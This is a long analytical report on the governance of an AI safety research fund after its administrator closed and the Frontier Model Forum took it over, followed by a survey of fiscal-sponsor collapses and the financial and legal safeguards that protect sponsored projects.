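Meridian Prime, by contrast, had no members, and nobody outside its board could appoint directors, according to its tax return. Its eight directors included Christie Todd Whitman, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. An AI company that disliked one of Meridian Prime's grants could complain or refuse to give more money, but it could not replace a director.

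The number of independent directors on a tax return does not show this difference. Independence on this form depends mainly on whether the organisation pays a director or does certain kinds of business with them, so a Microsoft employee can count as an independent director of an association that Microsoft helps to fund. The FMF's return for 2023–24 counts four of its five voting directors as independent. The fifth was presumably Meserole, whom the FMF paid. All eight of Meridian Prime's directors were independent by the same measure.

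As the return describes it, the FMF's conflict-of-interest policy does little to fill the gap. Directors must sign a statement each year that they have read the policy, and certain people must disclose financial interests and family relationships. But it is already public that the company representatives work for AI developers. Meridian Prime's policy required conflicted directors to abstain. That rule would be difficult to apply at the FMF, because all six directors work for companies that sell frontier models and would have to abstain from any decision about testing them.

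On the same return, the FMF reported having no written policy on keeping documents or protecting whistleblowers. The return covers the association's first year, when it had hardly any staff, and predates the transfer by about a year, so the FMF may well have adopted both policies since. Anyone who later investigated the second round would depend on the document policy, because they could use the scores and reviewers' notes as evidence only if the FMF had kept them.

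### The case for a manager close to the developers

In its transition notice, the AI Safety Fund presented the FMF's closeness to AI developers as an advantage, citing "its ability to align research investments with emerging AI safety priorities". A reasonable argument for this is that a developer may notice a dangerous ability in its own models months before outside researchers can test for it. The FMF's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about such abilities, and its working group on biological risks brought their experts together with outside specialists every two months. With this knowledge, the FMF could fund a test for a new danger before Meridian would have learned that the danger existed.

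The same knowledge could help the companies avoid unwelcome research. If they learn that all their models share an embarrassing weakness, the FMF could pay for work on it or decide that something else is more urgent, and outsiders would see only the project that was funded. Anyone who wanted an administrator like Meridian to keep the companies out of such decisions has good reason to object to the transfer, even if the FMF's staff are competent and honest.

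The second round is a poor test of whether the FMF aligns research with new priorities, because Meridian Prime had set the subjects in 2024. Most of the grants went to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which are also two of the FMF's main areas of work. This is equally consistent with the FMF favouring its own subjects and with Meridian choosing the projects, since Meridian had given those two subjects the larger budget limits.

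There is also no sign that the FMF removed projects whose results might embarrass the companies. The projects by Apollo Research and FAR.AI could both produce such results, and Nemesys Insights won its second grant despite its unflattering findings about an Amazon model.

But a list of winners can't show why the other proposals were rejected. Suppose that exactly 100 proposals arrived, that ten of them threatened to embarrass a funder, and that fair evaluators chose 11 without considering this. If every proposal had the same chance, all ten would be rejected about 29% of the time. A biased process could also approve one or two of them. To test for bias, an outsider would need the topics and review scores of the rejected proposals, and the FMF has published neither.

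The first round gives some evidence that a fund doesn't need an administrator as close to the industry as the FMF. SecureBio used a grant made under Meridian to produce its virology test, which AI developers found useful. Meridian could already ask the member companies for technical advice, so the FMF's advantage is probably limited to knowledge that the companies would share with their own association but not with an outside administrator.

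### The remaining money

The FMF intends to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". It has not said how much remains, but the amount is probably below $2.8 million, which is the fund's total minus both rounds. Meserole wrote in the annual report that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the AISF, which would leave less than $2 million. Subtracting the second round from the $7.55 million that Meridian Prime transferred leaves about $2.35 million, before the FMF's costs and any unpaid first-round grants. On either estimate, the fund could probably afford no more than four or five awards of the second round's average size.

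A narrow programme makes sense for a sum this small. Another open call could attract a hundred proposals, and most applicants would waste their time. A few well-chosen projects might also finish before the models they study go out of use.

But the FMF has not said who decides what counts as an urgent bottleneck. Under Meridian, applicants could suggest other topics within each broad subject. If the FMF's staff first ask the member companies what they need and then look for researchers to provide it, the companies will have much more influence over the research questions. The research could still be valuable, but it would resemble company-commissioned work more than independent inquiry. The FMF could reduce this problem by publishing its proposed topics and inviting criticism before it spends anything.

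The Forum could also give the final decision on AISF grants to an independent board like the one that controls publication of its laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, but it has announced no such plan.

Little further evidence had appeared by the summer of 2026. In August, the Frontier Model Forum's page for the fund listed the December 2025 announcement as its latest news and showed no new awards or conflict-of-interest policy for the fund. An earlier version of the page had invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds, but the August version did not. The Forum's list of updates in June included a February 2026 report on information sharing but nothing newer about the fund.

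More than a year after taking over the AISF, the FMF had completed a round that Meridian started but had not announced any project of its own choosing for the fund. This weakens the argument that a manager close to the developers can respond quickly to new dangers, though the FMF may have been preparing grants privately or had good reasons to wait. It has also paid for research outside the AISF, so the fund's page doesn't show everything the FMF supports.

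### The Lacuna Fund's different route

Meridian's closure also left the Lacuna Fund without an administrator. Meridian had served as the secretariat for this pooled fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm) and Canada's International Development Research Centre began in 2020. The fund paid for datasets used to train machine-learning systems, especially for people in low- and middle-income countries who were poorly represented in existing data. Its grantees created more than 75 datasets on agriculture, climate, health and languages.

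The Lacuna Fund (2025) reports that its leadership and management moved in July 2025 to partner institutions in Africa and Latin America, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, Chile's national AI centre, the African-language technology group Masakhane and research groups at the University of Pretoria. These institutions are in the regions the fund was meant to serve, whereas the association that took over the AISF is controlled by companies that had paid into the AISF and whose products its grantees test.

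The Lacuna Fund shows that a pooled fund could leave Meridian without going to its funders, even when one of them was a large technology company's philanthropic arm. But its transfer was not complete by July. Only 44 of the datasets were available through its website, which would stay online until the new managers set up a replacement. It is also unclear how much money moved with the fund, so its new managers may have had an easier task than an organisation taking on $7.55 million and over 100 pending proposals.

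Copying the Lacuna Fund's solution would have created a different conflict of interest for the AISF. The institutions best qualified to run the fund are those that study dangerous abilities in AI models, and many of them had probably applied for grants in January. If one of them had taken over in June, it might have had to judge its own proposals and its competitors', whereas the FMF at least was not competing for the grants.

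A charity outside the field could have avoided both conflicts. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, for example, already manages a pooled fund for the ten foundations behind Humanity AI. Such a charity would have had to learn about an unfamiliar programme in a few months and, like Meridian, would have needed technical reviewers. Neither Meridian nor the FMF has said publicly whether it approached one before moving the fund.

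## How sponsored projects lose their money or legal home, and what protects them

As far as outsiders can tell, Meridian closed without losing the AI Safety Fund's money. When other intermediaries failed, some projects lost their savings, while others kept their money but lost the organisation that could legally hold it, employ their staff and sign their contracts.

There seems to be no public count of such failures. *Setting the record straight* (Lara and Hoffman, 2026) cites a directory of 415 fiscal sponsors in the United States and Canada, with more than 20,000 projects between them. Lara and Hoffman both run large sponsors, so they have an interest in defending the practice, but the well-documented collapses involve only a small part of the field.

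### Restricted money spent on running costs

The San Francisco Parks Alliance was the fiscal sponsor of about 80 community groups, which used it much like a bank. In 2025 its leaders admitted spending at least $3.8 million of restricted funds on operating costs, KQED reported, and it closed that June. Sutro Stewards, which restores habitat and maintains trails, had close to $200,000 in reserves with the Alliance, according to *SF nonprofit subpoenaed after community groups report millions in donation money missing* (Pena, 2025). A balance with a sponsor is only an entry in the sponsor's books, without the insurance that would have protected a bank account of that size if the bank had failed.

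Some people knew about the problem a year before the closure. Drew Becher, the former chief executive, told the city's Board of Supervisors that he had learned of the misuse by May 2024, and Phil Ginsburg, the head of the parks department, heard about a "dire cash flow shortage" in June. Neither told the Port of San Francisco, which was counting on the Alliance to help pay for a new park, according to Mission Local (2025). The Port invited bids for construction in July and ended up $1.54 million short.

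The city had trouble finding out what had happened. A supervisor moved to subpoena the Alliance's former leaders after they failed to appear at a hearing (San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *SF Parks Alliance Hearing on July 17, 2025 at 10AM* (2025)). The former chief executive and treasurer then said the misuse happened without their knowledge (48 Hills' *Parks Alliance leaders accept no responsibility for the group's scandal and collapse* (2025)). If that is true, even the treasurer couldn't tell from the accounts he saw whose money the Alliance was spending.

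Two older cases involved Californian sponsors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported a state complaint that ZeroDivide had misappropriated about $530,000 meant for one sponsored project, Renaissance Journalism. More than 200 non-profits had money with the International Humanities Center when it failed. Texas Public Radio (2012) reported losses ranging from $6,000 for a bluebird club to $400,000 for a group that supports Afghan women. In LAist's *Fiscal sponsor's letter to nonprofits*, a member of one affected group said that the sponsor held the money, took a percentage and wrote the cheques. The group had no bank statement of its own to check.

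Donors to a donor-advised fund can be in the same position. Georgia's secretary of state barred SDG Impact Fund from operating as a charity in the state and alleged that its chief executive had mixed donors' money with his own and spent it on school fees, travel and property. One donor had given $1.9 million for a church and monastery that never received it, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia charity claiming $10B in assets barred after donor fund misuse allegations*. The chief executive replied that donors only recommend grants and the charity makes the final decision. That is the law, but it doesn't permit a charity's managers to spend the money on themselves.

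### Debts from another project or a donor

A sponsor can lose its projects' money without anyone intending to take it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia let some sponsored projects spend more than they had, and the debt grew quickly. The sponsor kept paying the bills, probably with money that other projects had saved. A financial review found that 24 active projects had lost $426,081, an average of about $17,750 each. Campaigners put the losses at $719,812 across 62 organisations, according to WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'*. The figures probably differ partly because the review covered only active projects.

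Outside parties can also claim the money. Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that housed projects including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a donor to the charities, went bankrupt in November 2022. In December 2023 the charities agreed to pay its bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

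US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, and state laws often reach back further. The estate doesn't have to prove that the recipient knew about a fraud. It can be enough that the company was insolvent when it paid and got too little of value in return, which is nearly always the case with a gift. (There is an exception for ordinary charitable gifts by individuals, but it doesn't cover gifts by companies.)

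Many of the projects at Effective Ventures were not separate legal entities, so a claim against the charities threatened projects that might never have received anything from FTX. Effective Ventures later began moving its projects into organisations of their own.

A pooled fund has a similar weakness. Suppose a company pays $2 million into a $10 million fund and goes bankrupt a year later, when the fund has spent $9 million. The company's bankruptcy estate could demand the $2 million back from the administrator, who has only $1 million left, some of it from other funders. The administrator would have to find the rest elsewhere or try to recover grants from researchers. Restricting the gift to AI safety research wouldn't help much, because the estate would be challenging the gift itself.

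### Seven months to find another sponsor

Open Collective Foundation (OCF) hosted over 600 small projects, which it called collectives. On 28 February 2024 it announced that it would dissolve (Strode 2024, *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*). Unlike the Parks Alliance, OCF still had its projects' money, and it promised to keep protecting that money.

In its email to the collectives, it said it had grown quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic without building the systems it needed. It offered too many complex services for what it earned, and it also paid fees to Open Collective Inc., which owned its software platform. It had stopped accepting new collectives in late 2023 while it looked for a solution, but concluded that it couldn't afford one.

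Open Collective Foundation gave the collectives these deadlines:

| Date in 2024 | What ended | Days after the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 March | Accepting donations | 16 |
| 30 June | Employing staff | 123 |
| 30 September | Spending or transferring money | 215 |

Seven months was long enough for collectives to move their bank balances, but those that relied on monthly donations had only 16 days. More than 200 collectives, about a third, asked for help finding a new sponsor. Open Collective's *Fiscal Hosting Options* listed sponsors willing to talk to them but warned that these had not necessarily been vetted. When the programme ended, OCF's board reported that some collectives had moved or founded their own charities and that many had closed, but it didn't give numbers for either group (Acuay and Westdijk (2024), in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors*).

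The See You Collective, a student fund at Clark University, shows how the closure could affect a very small project. It had raised $7,920 over two months and paid out $6,600 to students who were short of money. Nobody had stolen anything, but according to The Scarlet, the university's student newspaper, the fund stopped collecting money and giving it to students until it could find another organisation to do its accounts and taxes.

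Bigger projects are more attractive to a new sponsor. The Global Alliance for the Future of Food, with a budget in the millions, moved to Panorama Global after its previous sponsor closed unexpectedly. Panorama Global's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) describes an urgent search for the staff and systems the Alliance needed for its international work. Panorama says the move caused minimal interruption, though it was advertising its own services.

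### New owners for the back office

A project's legal home can stay the same while its administrative staff change employers. The New Venture Fund, the Windward Fund and the Hopewell Fund are charities that sponsor projects, and for years a private company, Arabella Advisors, supplied much of their administration. On 17 November 2025, Sunflower Services (2025) announced that it was buying Arabella's sponsorship business, including the operations team, and that Arabella would cease operations.

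The three charities own Sunflower, so the clients in effect took over their supplier. Together, the charities had supported nearly 200 projects and over $1.179 billion in resources during the previous year. The charities' projects kept the same legal sponsor, so if the change went as planned, this would be the mildest kind of disruption. But the buyer made the announcement, and the change took effect immediately, so the announcement is poor evidence that the projects had no trouble.

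The change did give the sponsors more control over the staff they depended on. Meridian Prime's case suggests that a sponsor with no employees of its own can become unable to operate while it is still solvent.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes by choice

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in 2026 that it would close, although it still had money. According to EA Funds, which had run it, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or less than $43,000 each on average. At the same time, EA Funds, now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched the Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team.

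The outgoing managers had other work that they considered more valuable, such as running organisations or new funding projects. Another reason for leaving was that grants to individuals, companies or projects close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the Centre. The fund's lead had begun to consider what the Centre could comfortably handle when deciding which grants to pursue. He thought this was a reasonable limit for the Centre to set, but didn't want to keep working within it.

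His experience suggests that legal hosting, usually seen as a purely administrative service, can also affect which research a fund supports. The Centre's limits could have this effect without anyone there rejecting a proposal, because a grantmaker who knows that an unusual grant will mean weeks of checks may stop looking for such grants.

The managers dropped the name because they thought the fund's reputation belonged mainly to the people who had chosen its grants. They also felt responsible to the donors who had trusted them with the remaining money. They planned to distribute up to three-quarters of it themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's funding platform. The rest would be a seed grant for the new fund. EA Funds puts that grant at about $1 million, so the total before the split was probably about $4 million.

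Habryka had also been an LTFF manager, and the plan would send up to about $3 million through a platform he had founded. Lightcone, his organisation, agreed to waive its 5% fees on this money, worth up to about $150,000. The extra money would still make his new platform larger and more attractive to applicants.

Almost all LTFF applications that applicants had agreed to share went to Lightcone Commons, so those applicants did not have to start again. The platform could support individuals and companies as well as charities. Applicants who wanted a small grant at any time of year could also try the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts open applications.

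EA Funds told applicants to expect longer waits during the new fund's first few months and didn't promise a response time. It expects most grants to be under $150,000, with few above $300,000. The new fund will support work on biosecurity and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI, so an LTFF applicant studying pandemics with no connection to AI could no longer get funding there. The fund plans to report its decision times and grant recipients before the end of the year.

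Other organisations have closed while they could still afford to do it properly. Avert, a British HIV charity, passed its work to three African organisations and closed in 2024 in fairly good financial health (Jóźwiak, 2025, *Is there a good way for an NGO to go out*). The closure specialists Jóźwiak interviewed said that too many chief executives ask for help late. Half of the organisations that call one British helpline about a possible closure are still open a year later, so asking for advice needn't mean giving up.

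### Sharing out a shortfall

Suppose a sponsor has only $2.5 million but owes $4 million: $2 million to project A, $1.5 million to project B and $0.5 million to project C. If the projects share the money pro rata, each gets the same fraction of what it is owed, 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5%.

If C's $500,000 is intact in an account that holds only C's money, C may be able to recover all of it. A and B then share the remaining $2 million. They are owed $3.5 million, so they get about 57 cents on the dollar. If A has the separate account instead, B and C share the remaining $500,000 and get 25 cents on the dollar.

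| Project | Owed | Everything shared | C has a separate account | A has a separate account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,142,857 | $2,000,000 |
| B | $1,500,000 | $937,500 | $857,143 | $375,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $312,500 | $500,000 | $125,000 |

So once the money is missing, a separate account only shifts the loss to the other projects. Separate accounts help more beforehand. If all three projects had them, the sponsor would have had to take the missing $1.5 million from a particular project's account, and that project might have noticed.

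Projects may also have to compete with other creditors. If the sponsor owes another $1 million to its landlord, suppliers and former employees, and everyone ranks equally, the $2.5 million covers half of the $5 million total debt, so the projects get 50 cents on the dollar. They get 62.5 cents only if the ordinary creditors have no claim on the projects' money. In practice, some creditors, including employees with recent unpaid wages, rank ahead of others, and the costs of the bankruptcy are also paid early.

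US bankruptcy law gives creditors a share of what the debtor owns. Section 541(d) of the Bankruptcy Code excludes property that the debtor holds only in name, for somebody else's benefit. A charity can argue that it held a restricted gift in this way, as a trustee for the gift's purpose. State law largely determines whether the argument succeeds, so the exact wording of the gift matters. A letter saying that the money "shall be used only for" testing AI models supports the argument much more strongly than one saying that the donor hopes it will be. If a sponsor's board sets aside some of the sponsor's unrestricted money for a project, creditors can usually reach that money.

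A restriction also can't protect money the sponsor has already spent, and gifts mixed in one account are hard to tell apart. Many courts limit what donors can trace to the lowest balance the account reached after their gifts arrived. If a mixed account fell to $400,000 in March and new donations brought it back to $2.5 million by June, earlier donors could trace no more than $400,000 between them, because the later money came from other people.

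A project inside its sponsor also can't easily sue the sponsor, because the project isn't a separate legal person. The donors or the state attorney general may have to enforce the restriction instead. Even if they succeed, a court may send the money to another charity with a similar purpose rather than to the project's leader.

A bankrupt intermediary can have far less cash than its listed assets suggest. Flipcause, a fundraising platform rather than a fiscal sponsor, collected donations for non-profits. In December 2025 it listed assets of $20.2 million, liabilities of $30.5 million and 3,635 non-profit creditors, according to Velie (2026), in *Bankruptcy hits nonprofits in San Luis Obispo, Santa Barbara counties*. Those assets would cover about 66 cents of each dollar it owed, but its only bank account held $70,000, enough to cover roughly a fifth of a cent.

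Flipcause's head also argued that donors had been paying Flipcause rather than the charities (The Spokesman-Review's *Over $175k in donations to Spokane-area nonprofits withheld*). If a court accepts this, the charities would have a much weaker claim that the money had always been theirs. A Colorado church that lost $28,000 meant for its food pantry was near the bottom of the creditor list and expected to recover none of it. It raised $27,000 from sympathetic donors instead (CBS News' *Colorado nonprofit takes a hit after donation site Flipcause declares bankruptcy*).

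Philanthropists can replace part of the money that a group of projects loses. After a large sponsor collapsed in San Francisco, local donors raised millions of dollars for a new third-party fund to distribute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Federation of Neighborhood Centers and Pennsylvania's attorney general supported the same model for Philadelphia, with relief equal or proportional to each project's loss. In the invented case above, $900,000 in donations would cover 60% of the $1.5 million shortfall and raise each project's recovery from 62.5 to 85 cents on the dollar.

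### What the protections cost

A separate account for each large project is probably the best protection against what happened in San Francisco and Philadelphia. The bank can decline a payment when the account is empty, so one project's overspending doesn't automatically become another's loss. The extra bank fees and bookkeeping could be too expensive for a sponsor with 600 tiny projects, but an AI safety fund with millions of dollars and a few dozen grants can easily afford them.

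An account wouldn't have protected the projects at Effective Ventures in the same way, because a claim against a charity can reach beyond the account that received the disputed gift. The projects needed separate legal entities to protect them from such a claim, each with its own board, tax filings and accounts. That is expensive for a two-person research group but reasonable for a $10 million fund.

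Audited accounts might have revealed the Parks Alliance's problem sooner if the auditors had compared restricted balances with the cash available to pay them. But an audit can cost a small charity tens of thousands of dollars, and it arrives months after the year it covers. A monthly statement of restricted balances and cash costs much less. In the invented insolvency, it would have shown $4 million in restricted balances and only $2.5 million in cash. The agreement should also require the administrator to warn funders and grantees about any shortfall. The Port went ahead with its contract even though somebody at the Parks Alliance knew about the problem.

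Late payments can be a better warning than any report. The fundraising platform Flipcause was contractually required to pass on donations within five days, but clients noticed delays about two years before it went bankrupt. One Californian charity, 17 Strong, cut back the donations it took through the platform and lost only $12,000, whereas another local fund lost $352,500. Regulators were slower to see the size of the problem. *Attorney General Bonta Warns Fundraising Platform Flipcause to Immediately Stop Its Operations* (California Attorney General's Office, November 2025) put the delayed donations at about $500,000. A month later, the platform owed non-profits $29 million.

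A project that sees such a warning needs the right to leave its sponsor. Social Good Fund's *Terminating Your Sponsorship Agreement* lets a project's director begin termination with a signed letter. But the AISF seems to have been run as the administrator's own programme, and a fund of that kind has no separate director to send a letter. Its funders would have needed an exit clause in their own agreements with Meridian Prime.

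Paying grantees in advance protects them from almost every kind of failure at the administrator, because the money is already in their accounts. But if a grantee abandons the project, the administrator has no unpaid instalment to withhold. A bankruptcy trustee may also challenge payments the administrator made shortly before it collapsed. For a one-year project, paying six months at a time is a sensible compromise, since it covers the next few salaries and leaves the administrator a second instalment to withhold.

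Funders can limit their losses if the administrator fails by paying it only when it is ready to make awards. But this also lets them withhold the money if they dislike the list of winners. Giving the administrator the whole budget upfront makes it more independent of its funders, but puts more money at risk if it fails. For research that might embarrass the funders, that risk is probably worth taking, with separate accounts to limit it.

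A closing reserve pays for an intermediary's last months, when income has stopped but somebody must still answer emails and file tax returns. NEO Law Group (2025), a law firm for non-profits, lists accumulated holiday pay among the costs a sponsor may not expect. If ten employees each have 20 unused days worth $400 a day, the sponsor owes them $80,000 immediately. Without a reserve, such costs can come out of the money for projects. In the three-project example, $200,000 in closing costs would reduce each project's share from 62.5 to 57.5 cents on the dollar.

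A reserve could have given Open Collective Foundation's collectives more than 16 days to find another way of accepting donations, though it wouldn't have saved the foundation's business model. On a $10 million fund, a 2% reserve would be $200,000, less than half of an average second-round AISF award. The agreement should require any unspent reserve to go to research.

It would be even cheaper to have an outside custodian receive copies of the grant contracts, payment schedules and review scores every month. The copies would have been useful when Meridian Prime lost access to its accounting system. They shouldn't go to the funders, because reviewers may write more cautiously if a company can read their notes.

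### Agreeing on a successor before it is needed

Projects at Open Collective Foundation would have benefited from a named successor that had already agreed to take them. For a pooled fund, the agreement would normally name a second choice too, since the first may have closed or lost interest by the time it is needed. Successors will want to know the fund's size and the fee before they agree, and may ask for a small annual payment to stay ready. Funders also have to check every year or two that the arrangement still works.

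A successor clause can protect neutrality if it excludes any organisation that a funder owns, controls or can appoint directors to. That wording would have ruled out the Frontier Model Forum as the AISF's manager. The clause could also exclude organisations with pending applications.

These exclusions leave fewer candidates, and a closing administrator may have only weeks to find a replacement. To allow more time, the agreement can let an established fiscal sponsor hold the money and pay existing grants for up to a year, without choosing new ones, while the funders look for a permanent administrator. Grantees would still get their instalments, but applicants in an unfinished round would have to wait longer.

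Requiring funders to consent to the transfer would prevent an administrator from passing the fund to whoever is available. It would also have let the charities' funders question a sudden change like the sale of Arabella's business, if their agreements covered suppliers as well as sponsors. But funders could also use their consent to choose a friendlier manager. The AISF began with four companies and four philanthropic partners, so a simple majority vote could have tied, and a unanimity rule would have let any one company block a candidate. Requiring a majority within each group would have let the philanthropists reject the industry's association without letting them impose their own choice on the companies.

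The clause should also bind the successor to existing promises, such as Meridian Prime's assurance to critics of the AISF's funders. A sentence requiring any new manager to keep such promises and judge pending applications under the published criteria and conflict-of-interest rules would have given applicants something to rely on. It would have been easy to add in 2023, when nobody yet had a reason to object.
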